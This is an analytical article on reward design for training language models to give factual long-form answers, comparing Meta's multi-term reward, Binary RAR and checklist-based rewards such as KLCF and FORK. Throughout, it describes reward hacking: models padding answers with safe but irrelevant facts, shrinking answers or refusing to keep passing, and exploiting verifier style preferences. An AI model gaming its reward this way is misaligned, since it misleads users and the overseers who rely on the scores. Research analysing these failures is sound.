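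Restoring the detail term at its low weight added 3.8 supported claims per answer and 2.0 unsupported ones, so about a third of the extra claims failed the check. Without the relevance term, almost all the claims added by the same change had been supported. The difference would make sense if the judge kept the model on the subject, because specific facts about a person or an event are more likely to be wrong than general statements about the field.

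At the higher detail weight, the model wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer, 88% more than the base model, with precision still 22 points higher. But its win rate fell to 45.7%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had returned. They consider both the main model and the one with the low detail weight reasonable, depending on whether a user wants a focused answer or additional background. VeriScore could not have identified the good settings, because the run with the worst win rate scores higher than the main model on both precision and supported claims.

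### The penicillin answers under this reward

The arithmetic below illustrates Chen and colleagues' formula using the five penicillin answers, which they did not score themselves. It assumes that the verifier labels every claim correctly and that the judge prefers only B and C to the reference answer.

| Answer | First term only | With relevance (μ = 0.1) | With relevance and detail (μ = λ = 0.1) |
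|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| B: detailed with errors | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| C: detailed and clean | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| D: padded | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| E: declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first term alone, the padded answer, D, scores slightly higher than C. The relevance bonus puts C ahead, which no choice of $K$ could do under $F_1@K$. The short, accurate answer, A, also scores much closer to B than it did under $F_1@20$.

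D still comes second, well above B. The gap between them in the first term is 0.19, so B would overtake D only if the bonus for relevance were larger than that. But a larger bonus would let a response make up for lower precision by winning the comparison, and the judge does not check facts. At $\mu = 0.1$, a win adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision, and at 0.2 it would add as much as twenty.

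D's above-average score matters more for training. If the five answers formed one group and $\mu$ were 0.1, the advantages under Dr. GRPO would be +0.34 for C, +0.25 for D, +0.16 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.70 for E. Training would make D, the padded answer, more likely and A, the short, accurate one, slightly less likely. E scores zero whether or not the model knows anything about penicillin, so the model cannot learn from this reward when to decline a question.

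The middle column also depends on the judge treating D's extra facts as padding. If it counted them as thoroughness and preferred D to the reference, D would score 1.05 and rank first again.

### Evidence outside Meta's experiments

Other papers soon used rewards of this kind as baselines, including *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which proposes an all-or-nothing reward instead. *Only Say What You Know* reports precision and recall separately for models trained with a three-term reward of the same form. On Llama-3.1-8B, precision hardly moved, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. On Qwen3-8B, precision went from 60.2% to 60.3% and recall fell from 79.4% to 78.0%. Precision rose by about two points on the larger Qwen3-14B and fell by about two on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

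These results are much weaker than Meta's, but the experiment wasn't a close replication. GPT-5 was the checker, the benchmarks were somewhat different, and the Llama model started with much higher precision than Meta had measured, so it had less room to improve. The reward was also a baseline for a competing method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own proposal. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce Meta's method with a tenth of the published training and also did not recover its gains.

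Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked their results, citing the cost of human fact-checking. Min and colleagues put that cost at about $4 per answer. At that rate, checking every answer in the evaluation would be too expensive, but checking a sample of 200 would cost $800. Even if these longer answers cost several times as much to check, the sample would cost little compared with a cluster of 72 H100s.

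They also warn that training against one verification system may fit a model to that system's peculiarities. To reduce the risk, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for checking during training and VeriScore's original, smaller extractor and verifier for evaluation. Using different models guards against a policy that exploits one model's mistakes, but it does less about faults in the procedure, because both versions follow the same steps and search with Google. A policy that learned to prefer facts that are easy to find in search results would look more accurate under both.

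Of the three main measures, only the win rate does not depend on VeriScore. It is useful for judging relevance but is weak evidence of truth, since the same GPT-4o judge preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen's 68% of the time even though QwQ's precision was 13 points lower.

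## An all-or-nothing reward for answers without errors

Meta's reward needed extra terms because a model could raise its precision score by adding safe but unhelpful facts. In October 2025, Tong Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, with no credit for individual claims.

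### One verdict on the whole answer

The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4.1 selected the ones that call for checkable facts. Before training, Tong Chen and colleagues ran a Google search for each question, stored up to ten pages, and dropped questions with fewer than three reliable pages. When the model being trained writes an answer, a keyword search picks eight passages of about 512 tokens (word pieces) each from the stored pages. Qwen3-32B then reads the question, the answer and the passages, and returns a brief reason and a score.

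An all-or-nothing reward takes much less work than checking individual claims. The modest training run described earlier would need 40,000 verdicts instead of 800,000, and no web searches during training. It also avoids splitting the answer into claims, which can drop a number or leave a pronoun unexplained, and the verifier can detect errors that span several sentences, such as events in the wrong order.

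The standard is also more lenient than VeriScore's, which requires support, because Binary RAR penalizes only clear contradictions, such as a wrong date. It doesn't penalize information that the passages don't mention, and the verifier's instructions state that "Omitting information is not a factual error."

The difference is large in practice. In Song and colleagues' sample, search results contradicted fewer than 3% of claims, so more than 97% would have passed under the lenient standard. That standard protects true claims that the search missed, but it also protects invented ones. If a biography of a little-known chemist makes up a childhood in Lyon and none of the stored pages mention her childhood, the answer still earns a reward of 1. Caching makes this more likely because the search happens before the model writes its answer. The stored pages cover what the question asks about but may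 not cover anything else the model adds.

A verifier that reads the whole answer at once may also miss errors. In Niwa and colleagues' test, the smaller open models became far too lenient when they saw the full answer. Those models judged single claims, so the result may not apply to Qwen3-32B's task, but it is a reason to check how many errors Qwen3-32B misses.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Tong Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, and online training with two other rewards, one from a language model judge that rated general quality and one based on VeriScore.

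| Training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Offline DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, judge's rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

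The long-form figure is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about often obscure people, places and other subjects. The short-form figure is the share of wrong answers on trivia and graduate-level science questions when the model may abstain. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1 picks a model's answers over reference answers, with a correction for length. It is also one of the ten skill tests. The other nine cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

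Training on the judge's rating made long answers less accurate, which fits Schulman's worry about rewarding whatever sounds right. Binary RAR cut long-form hallucination by 24.4 percentage points and short-form hallucination by 33.0, while scores on the skill tests changed little.

The biographies show how the model achieved this. Total claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had cut claims at random, only about four supported claims would have remained in each biography. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, even though the reward penalized only contradictions. One likely reason is that a model can't tell which of its guesses the stored pages will contradict, so it does best to drop doubtful guesses in general.

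On short questions, much of the improvement came from abstention. The trained model declined 55.2% of the trivia questions, and the share it got right fell from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so training had taught it to assert less without much changing what it knew.

### What the VeriScore comparison can show

The VeriScore reward did almost as well as Binary RAR on long answers but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Tong Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which the model wrote true but irrelevant statements, or general ones that are trivially true.

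The VeriScore baseline appears to have had no relevance term to prevent this. Tong Chen and colleagues describe its reward as the percentage of supported claims, and they used the judge's rating as a separate baseline. Meta's precision-only reward also lowered the win rate until the team added a relevance term. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Binary RAR preserves quality better than precision alone, but it doesn't show that Binary RAR beats a graded reward with a relevance term.

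Two details of the set-up could have biased the comparison, in opposite directions. The long-form evaluation used the same prompts for extracting and verifying claims as the VeriScore reward, which should have favoured the VeriScore model. But that model trained for only 1,000 steps, against about 2,000 for Binary RAR, because its general skills were deteriorating. This deterioration was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where the VeriScore reward lowered AlpacaEval by 3.3 points, from 41.7 to 38.4, while Binary RAR raised it to 43.0.

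A relevance term may not always matter much. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* trained a model on Meta's reward with and without it, and the long-form scores differed by less than two points. The judge preferred the trained model's answers only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of roughly 0.3. These runs were much shorter than Meta's.

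*Only Say What You Know* provides the missing comparison, because it trained five models with Binary RAR and with a three-term reward like Meta's. It measured them by $F_1@K$:

| Model | Before training | Three-term reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

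The two rewards are practically tied, with averages of 64.3 and 64.4. Even the large gain on Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence for either. It came entirely from recall, which rose as much under Binary RAR (to 81.0%) as under the three-term reward, although Binary RAR gives no credit for extra facts. Some other part of training, such as the examples used to teach the Llama models to reason, may have caused the gain.

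The rerun also failed to reproduce the original result on biographies. Tong Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, whereas *Only Say What You Know* found a slight fall, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The papers used different checkers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap on the same model and kind of question. The method seems more likely to depend on details of the training, and Binary RAR was again only a baseline in the rerun.

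### The case against partial credit

Tong Chen and colleagues argue that a graded score, unlike a binary one, can reward a model for style. The way GRPO uses rewards supports their argument. Suppose a verifier rates four accurate answers 8, 9, 9 and 10 out of 10, and the differences reflect only how confident the writing sounds. GRPO turns these ratings into advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so a trivial difference in style affects training as strongly as a real difference in accuracy. Under a binary reward, all four answers earn 1 and style has no effect.

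*Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models to solve physics problems, similarly argues that when every attempt is wrong, a graded reward still ranks them and can reinforce the one with the neatest mathematical formatting. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, points out that a graded reward gives the model a signal to learn from even when no attempt fully succeeds. This signal is useful if the score measures the actual goal, but if it measures only a proxy, the model can raise its score without getting better.

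To test their explanation, Tong Chen and colleagues trained with three other rewards:

- In one, the same verifier read the whole answer but gave a rating from 0 to 10. The model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles.
- Another was the percentage of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model wrote correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
- The last was VeriScore turned into a binary reward, with a threshold of 0.5. It was still sensitive to style, and the quality of the answers still suffered.

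The result for binary VeriScore counts against the claim that a binary signal is enough. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer with ten unsupported claims can pass if the model adds ten easy true ones. Binary RAR prevents this because true statements can't make up for a contradiction, and much of its robustness may come from this rule. A useful test would be to split the answer into claims and give 0 if the evidence contradicts any of them. This would show whether reading the whole answer at once also matters.

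A binary reward does not completely remove the effect of style, because the verifier's verdicts vary. If one way of presenting the same facts passes 60% of the time and another passes 50%, the first earns more on average, and training will favour it. The variability is also useful, because it makes the reward depend on the number of errors. In principle, one false date and five false dates both earn 0, but if the verifier independently catches each error with a probability of one half, an answer with one error passes half the time and an answer with five passes about 3% of the time.

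### Long answers and identical rewards

The more claims an answer contains, the more chances it has to fail. If each claim independently avoids contradiction with probability $q$, an answer with $n$ claims earns a reward of 1 with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.97$, roughly the rate in Song and colleagues' sample, an answer with 20 claims passes 54% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 30% of the time. If every claim instead needed support, which 55% of claims in the sample had, an answer with 20 claims would pass about six times in a million. Errors tend to cluster in topics the model knows poorly, so long answers pass more often than this calculation suggests. Still, requiring only that no claim be contradicted does much to make an all-or-nothing reward workable for long answers.

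The verifier's false alarms also penalize longer answers. If it wrongly flags a contradiction in 2% of accurate claims, answer C, the detailed, error-free penicillin answer with sixteen claims, loses its reward 28% of the time, while the short answer A, with two claims, loses it 4% of the time.

These odds matter because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail or all pass. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each.

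*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a pass/fail reward that gave a non-zero score to only 21 of 6,000 attempts at medical questions. Answers that met about 90% of the weighted criteria still scored zero. Each question had six attempts, and for at least 979 of the 1,000 questions all six scored zero, which left no training signal. Graded versions of the same reward gave a non-zero score to 62% of attempts.

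A common remedy is to drop questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 in any group with unequal scores, whether the rewards are binary or graded. *Physics-R1* argues that a binary reward gives the greatest possible variance after this filtering, but that is no reason to prefer it, since graded rewards give the same variance. The filtering also removes the questions the model always gets wrong, where it hallucinates most reliably.

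*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* supports this with a proof that repeated GRPO training with a binary reward and a KL penalty raises the probability of success above the starting model's, to a level that depends on the starting model. The method amplifies successes that the model already has. On a question about an obscure person, the one passing answer in a group of eight may well be short or hedged, in which case training most strongly teaches the model to write less. That is appropriate if the model lacks the knowledge, but it becomes a problem if the habit spreads to questions that the model could answer in detail.

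### What preserves the detail

Binary RAR has no way to detect that spread. If the verifier catches the errors in B, the five penicillin answers score as follows:

| Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: short | 1 | +0.5 |
| B: detailed with errors | 0 | −2.0 |
| C: detailed and clean | 1 | +0.5 |
| D: padded | 1 | +0.5 |
| E: declines | 1 | +0.5 |

This reward improves on the claim-counting rewards in some ways. The padded answer no longer scores higher than the clean one, and the answer with four false claims is the only one that training makes less likely. But the best answer, C, gets the same reward as a refusal. Adding a fact also never raises the expected reward. If an answer has probability $Q$ of passing and the model adds a claim that would pass with probability $p$, the answer's probability of passing becomes $Qp$, which is lower than $Q$ unless the claim is certain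 to pass.

The detail therefore has to come from the starting model, and the KL penalty is what holds the policy to it. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training models with verbal feedback, gives the standard formula for the policy that best balances a reward against this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a binary reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write C as E, the trained model will be too. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses this property to show theoretically that the method makes answers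 with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones.

The guarantee is limited because error-free answers tend to be short. Suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer 90% of the time, a short one 9% of the time, and declines 1% of the time, and that refusals always pass. On a familiar topic, where 30% of detailed answers and 90% of short ones pass, the passing answers are about 75% detailed, 22% short and 3% refusals. On an obscure topic, where the pass rates are 1% and 30%, they are about 20% detailed, 59% short and 22% refusals. The share of detailed answers on the obscure topic therefore falls from 90% to about 20%, even though the starting model's preferences among passing answers haven't changed.

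This is close to what a reader would want, since the model stays detailed where it is usually right and becomes brief where it is usually wrong. But the result depends on the starting model's habits, so if that model pads its answers, training on this reward will not stop it.

An ablation by Tong Chen and colleagues shows that actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing answers too short to be informative, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. With $\beta$ at 0.003, its answers stayed detailed. Their discussion of the ablation doesn't name the model, so these settings may not apply to the Qwen3-8B results. The ablation shows that models can cheat by giving shorter answers if the penalty is weak, although the paper's lay summary states that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

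The formula does not explain why a threefold change in $\beta$ should matter so much. At both settings, $\exp(1/\beta)$ is so large that practically only passing answers should remain, in the same proportions. The difference probably comes from how training proceeds. GRPO works from a few sampled answers at a time, and an update based on one question also affects the answers to others. Short answers pass more often, so training favors brevity in general, and a weak penalty does little to counter this. Someone has to choose $\beta$ using a separate measure of usefulness, such as AlpacaEval, because the reward itself rises as the answers get shorter.

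In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward, which gives 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted. They compared each answer with a checklist to measure coverage, the share of important points that the answer includes.

| Model and training | Fully supported answers (%) | Factual sentences per answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
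| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4 | 16.0 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2 | 11.7 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6 | 19.4 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2 | 8.6 | 0.163 |

The share of fully supported answers roughly doubled on both models, but the answers left out much more of the requested information. Qwen3-4B also got worse at creative writing, with its win rate falling from 20.8% to 10.8%. In early runs on the DeepSeek model, answers shrank within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones. Answers to hard questions also rarely earned the reward. Even after training, fewer than 1% of the biographies Qwen3-4B wrote from memory had no unsupported sentences.

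These results don't directly contradict those of Tong Chen and colleagues, because a standard that requires support gives a model more reason to say less. Wang and colleagues also list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so the two experiments may have differed in the KL penalty, which matters most for detail. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the KL penalty and added a separate term for information density to the reward. This term rewards detail explicitly, but it doesn't measure whether an answer contains the particular facts the reader needs.

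## Checklists that measure what an answer leaves out

A reward for error-free answers can teach a model to say less, and a general demand for more detail does not easily reverse this. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 study from Peking University and Xiaomi, rewarded Qwen3-4B for long-form answers in which a verifier found every claim supported. The share of biographies that met this standard rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained model refused about 30% of the biography requests, and a refusal with no claims counts as correct.

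The reward already included a small penalty for answers with little detail. A language model rated how informative each answer was, and the reward fell by 0.2 if the answer was sufficient but had no extra detail, by 0.1 if it had some, and not at all if it was rich. An answer with any unsupported claim lost a full point. A rich answer therefore had a higher expected reward than one with no extra detail only if it was less than 20 percentage points more likely to contain an unsupported claim. Accuracy held up, but answers stayed short.

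The researchers also tried two alternatives. The first gave a bonus to answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. It hardly changed the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the trained model's short, accurate answers to the original's long, error-filled ones. The second used the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks.

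Unlike these countermeasures, a checklist, which researchers usually call a rubric, specifies which information the reader needs. Someone writes down in advance what a good answer to each question should contain, and the reward is the share of those points that the answer covers. On the ten key facts about penicillin, the five sample answers score 0.2 for A (short), 0.8 for B (detailed with errors), 0.8 for C (detailed and clean), 0.2 for D (padded) and 0 for E (declines).

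D's eighteen filler claims add nothing to its coverage score. But B and C get the same score, and in a GRPO group both would have an advantage of +1.2. Coverage doesn't penalize false claims, so a model that is unsure of a fact always does best to guess, because the guess may match a point on the list. Coverage therefore needs a second term for truth, and the four methods below differ mainly in who writes the list and how they supply that term.

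### Key points from two stronger models

Several of the same researchers switched to checklists in *From Refuse to Richness*, whose all-or-nothing reward halved coverage on one model. Yudong Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of key points for every question. GPT-OSS-120B then merged the drafts, removed duplicates and kept at most 25 points. Each point is either required or optional, and a point is required if either draft marked it so. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

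$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if any required point is missing} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if none is missing} \end{cases}$$

An answer gets no credit for optional points unless it covers all the required ones. If a list has no optional points, an answer that covers every point scores 0.8.

They trained two small models on 4,000 questions, half of which came with a document to answer from. Let $G$ be 1 if every factual sentence in an answer has support and 0 otherwise. They compared four rewards: $G$ alone, $C$ alone, $0.5G + 0.5C$, and $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$, where $R$ is a bonus for winning a comparison with the original model's answer. They also tested an adaptation of Meta's reward, which added its detail and relevance terms to $G$.

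| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported (%) | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported (%) | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4 | 0.459 | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 51.2 | 0.163 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8 | 0.418 | 49.6 | 0.223 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 14.9 | 0.528 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8 | 0.480 | 49.9 | 0.457 |
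| Support, coverage, relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 38.2 | 0.461 |

When Qwen was trained on coverage alone, its answers grew from 16 factual sentences to 36, and the share with full support fell by more than half, as the arithmetic predicts. This model did best at creative writing, where its win rate rose from 20.8% to 37.6%, but fiction contains few factual claims that could be wrong.

The detail and relevance terms left coverage below its starting level on both models, even though Qwen's answers contained more factual sentences. Rewarding more supported sentences therefore did not produce the facts on the lists. The sum of support and coverage did much better on the DeepSeek model, with almost as many fully supported answers as the strict reward and nearly three times its coverage. On Qwen, it raised the share of fully supported answers by only 4.4 points. Yudong Wang and colleagues prefer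 the version with the relevance bonus because only it improved support, creative writing and a separate checklist benchmark on both models.

These averages combine four tests, and the gains came mostly from the tests that supply a document. When Qwen wrote biographies from memory, coverage was about 0.39 before training and below 0.05 after training with any of the rewards, including coverage alone. The untrained DeepSeek model scored about 0.05 on the same test, so Qwen's high starting figure may be a quirk of the evaluation. Even so, the results don't suggest that a checklist helped either model recall facts about people.

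### Points collected from web pages

Yuhao Wang, Ruiyang Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built their lists from search results. Their method, RioRAG, which they published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, is for models that read retrieved web pages before they answer. For each of 10,000 training questions, a language model extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from each page separately. A second step merges duplicates and drops irrelevant points to form one checklist. The reward is the share of nuggets that the answer contains, which the method reduces for long answers. If $s$ is the coverage, $l$ the answer's length and $l_0$ the length allowed without penalty, then

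$$r = s \cdot \exp\left[-k\left(\frac{l - l_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right] \quad \text{when } l > l_0$$

and $r = s$ for shorter answers. The constants $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ set how sharply the penalty grows.

The length penalty was a response to reward hacking. Without it, the model often wrote overly long answers while its reward stayed almost unchanged. On LongFact, its answers contained 56.2% of the reference facts without the penalty and 72.8% with it. An untrained model with the same kind of search results scored 49.6%, and one trained offline with DPO scored 62.8%. Replacing the checklist with a single rating from a 32-billion-parameter judge gave 54.7%, which supports checking specific points.

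On RAGChecker, a collection of ten question sets, the measured hallucination rate fell from 37.0% to 20.9%, although the reward has no separate term for truth. This is probably because the model reads the pages the checklist is drawn from, so the easiest way to cover more nuggets is to restate those pages. The same reward would encourage a model answering from memory to guess, because it would have no pages to restate.

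The checklist also depends on the pages being accurate. Yuhao Wang and colleagues describe their method as checking across sources, but the instructions for merging do not require two pages to agree. The model is told to combine duplicates and, where pages conflict, to write that some studies suggest one thing and others another. A false statement on only one page can therefore become a point the answer must include.

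### Lists limited to what the model already knows

A checklist written by a stronger model may contain facts that a small model never learned, and rewarding coverage then encourages the small model to invent them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) proposed a method called KLCF to avoid this. The model's base version, before any fine-tuning, writes eight answers to each question. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia passages. A filter then takes the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant items. For the 14-billion-parameter version, filtering reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11 checklist items.

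During training, a verifier marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. If $c$, $d$ and $m$ are the three counts, then

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+d+m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Contradicting an item lowers recall no more than omitting it, so the precision term has to discourage wrong attempts. Neither term detects false claims about things not on the list. For those, Li and colleagues trained a small model on the verified claims to estimate how likely a new claim is to be true, and they average its estimates over the whole answer. The main reward is a weighted sum of recall, precision and this average, with smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

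The results for Qwen2.5-14B show what each part contributes. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and its recall measure counts supported claims up to a fixed number rather than checklist items. The win rate is against the base model on LongFact.

| Weights on recall, precision, truth | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
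| Base model | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 (checklist only) | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (main version) | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |
| 0, 0, 1 (truth only) | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |

Training with the checklist alone left precision slightly below the base model's on LongWiki, and training with the truth score alone cut recall almost in half. Combining them improved both precision and recall. The judge preferred the checklist-only model to the base model 95% of the time, although its instructions were to consider factuality as well as completeness. This is further evidence that such judges miss many false claims. The base model was also easy to beat, because it had only ten worked examples of how to answer questions.

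Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in this training, yet answers grew from around 100 tokens to around 700. The KL penalty kept answers detailed under Binary RAR, but here the checklist did so by rewarding particular facts. The method is also fast because it needs no searches during training. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. Preparation took about 20 hours, but later runs can reuse it.

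One comparison weakens the case for choosing facts so carefully. Li and colleagues also used FActScore plus a simple count of claims to train a version of the model that had already learned to reason. The combined score for precision and recall on LongFact was 68.5% with the count and 69.2% with KLCF. The count did slightly better on Factory-Hard, at 24.7% against 24.2%, and KLCF led by 4.1 points on LongWiki. But recall here measures the number of supported facts, so these scores cannot show whether KLCF's facts were more useful. KLCF did have a higher win rate with the judge on LongFact, at 79.3% against 70.3%.

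In one example answer, about the human rights lawyer Amal Clooney, the model before this training got her birthday, Oxford college and American law school wrong. The trained model corrected all three, but it also padded the answer with sections on her "impact and legacy" and on criticism "from some quarters", without naming any critics.

### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Training a model only for coverage can make its answers much worse. In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions with checklists written by language models. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

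When someone asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then answered the same question several more times. In a physics problem, the model calculated the right result, then added a "verification" that contradicted it. The checklist didn't cover the repetition or the error, so neither lowered the model's reward.

A better verifier does not solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run with a strong verifier. Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same group of frontier models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they worked without the checklist. The verifier applied the checklist correctly, but the checklist rewarded completeness much more directly than it penalised errors or padding.

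The remedy that Ryu and colleagues propose, called FORK, divides an answer into $n$ units of about a sentence each. A grader decides whether each unit is necessary ($N_i = 1$) and whether it is correct ($C_i = 1$). Precision is the share of units that are both, and recall is the weighted coverage of the checklist:

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}}$$

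With $\beta = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. FORK decides which sentences are necessary by giving each checklist item one unit of credit and splitting it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat one fact, each gets a quarter of the credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer.

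This works better than asking the grader directly which sentences are necessary. Removing up to 40% of the sentences in a sample of answers, starting with the unnecessary ones, barely reduced coverage when the credits were used to identify them, but coverage fell steadily when the grader was asked directly. Adding two general items to the checklist, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct, hardly helped, with a win rate of 4.3%.

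With $\beta = 1$, FORK kept most of the gain in coverage (32.5%), raised the share of necessary and correct sentences to 53.2%, and won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, it won 74.1%, compared with 7.1% when only coverage was rewarded. A simpler reward, based on a grader's choice of the better whole answer, led to win rates of 65.4% and 71.6% but less coverage.

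GPT-5.4 also rated factual correctness from 1 to 7, a less prominent result that matters more for hallucination. The untrained model scored 4.90, the coverage-only model 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81. FORK prevented nearly all the accuracy loss from coverage-only training, but it did not make answers more accurate than the untrained model's. Ryu and colleagues describe no document search in the correctness check, so the grader appears to rely largely on its own knowledge. Verifiers did worst under that condition in Niwa and colleagues' tests.

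The penicillin answers show how the two ways of adding truth to coverage differ. The calculation treats all ten facts as required and equally important. For FORK, it also treats each claim as one unit and every true claim except D's filler as necessary. The refusal, E, gets −0.2 in the middle column because Yudong Wang and colleagues penalise answers too short to judge.

| Answer | Coverage | Support and coverage | FORK (β = 1) |
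|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| B: detailed with errors | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| C: detailed and clean | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| D: padded | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| E: declines | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both combinations put C first and keep D well below it. Neither $F_1@K$ nor Binary RAR does both. The sum of support and coverage ranks B below the short answer because any unsupported sentence removes half the reward. FORK ranks B second, with an advantage of about +1.0 in a GRPO group, because it penalizes B's four false sentences exactly as much as it would penalize four true but useless ones. That may suit a reader who mainly dislikes verbosity, but it is a weak penalty for a wrong dose in a medical answer.

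### Who writes the list

A checklist turns a judgement of what matters into a number. In most of these methods, a language model writes the checklist, and its lists differ from those people write. *RubricBench* (2026) finds that the best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the criteria on the human lists. Of the model-written criteria, 17.9% fell into the lowest category of necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. When a user asked for a program to "handle all cases", which is impossible, the human list required the answer to say so, while the model's list checked for particular software libraries.

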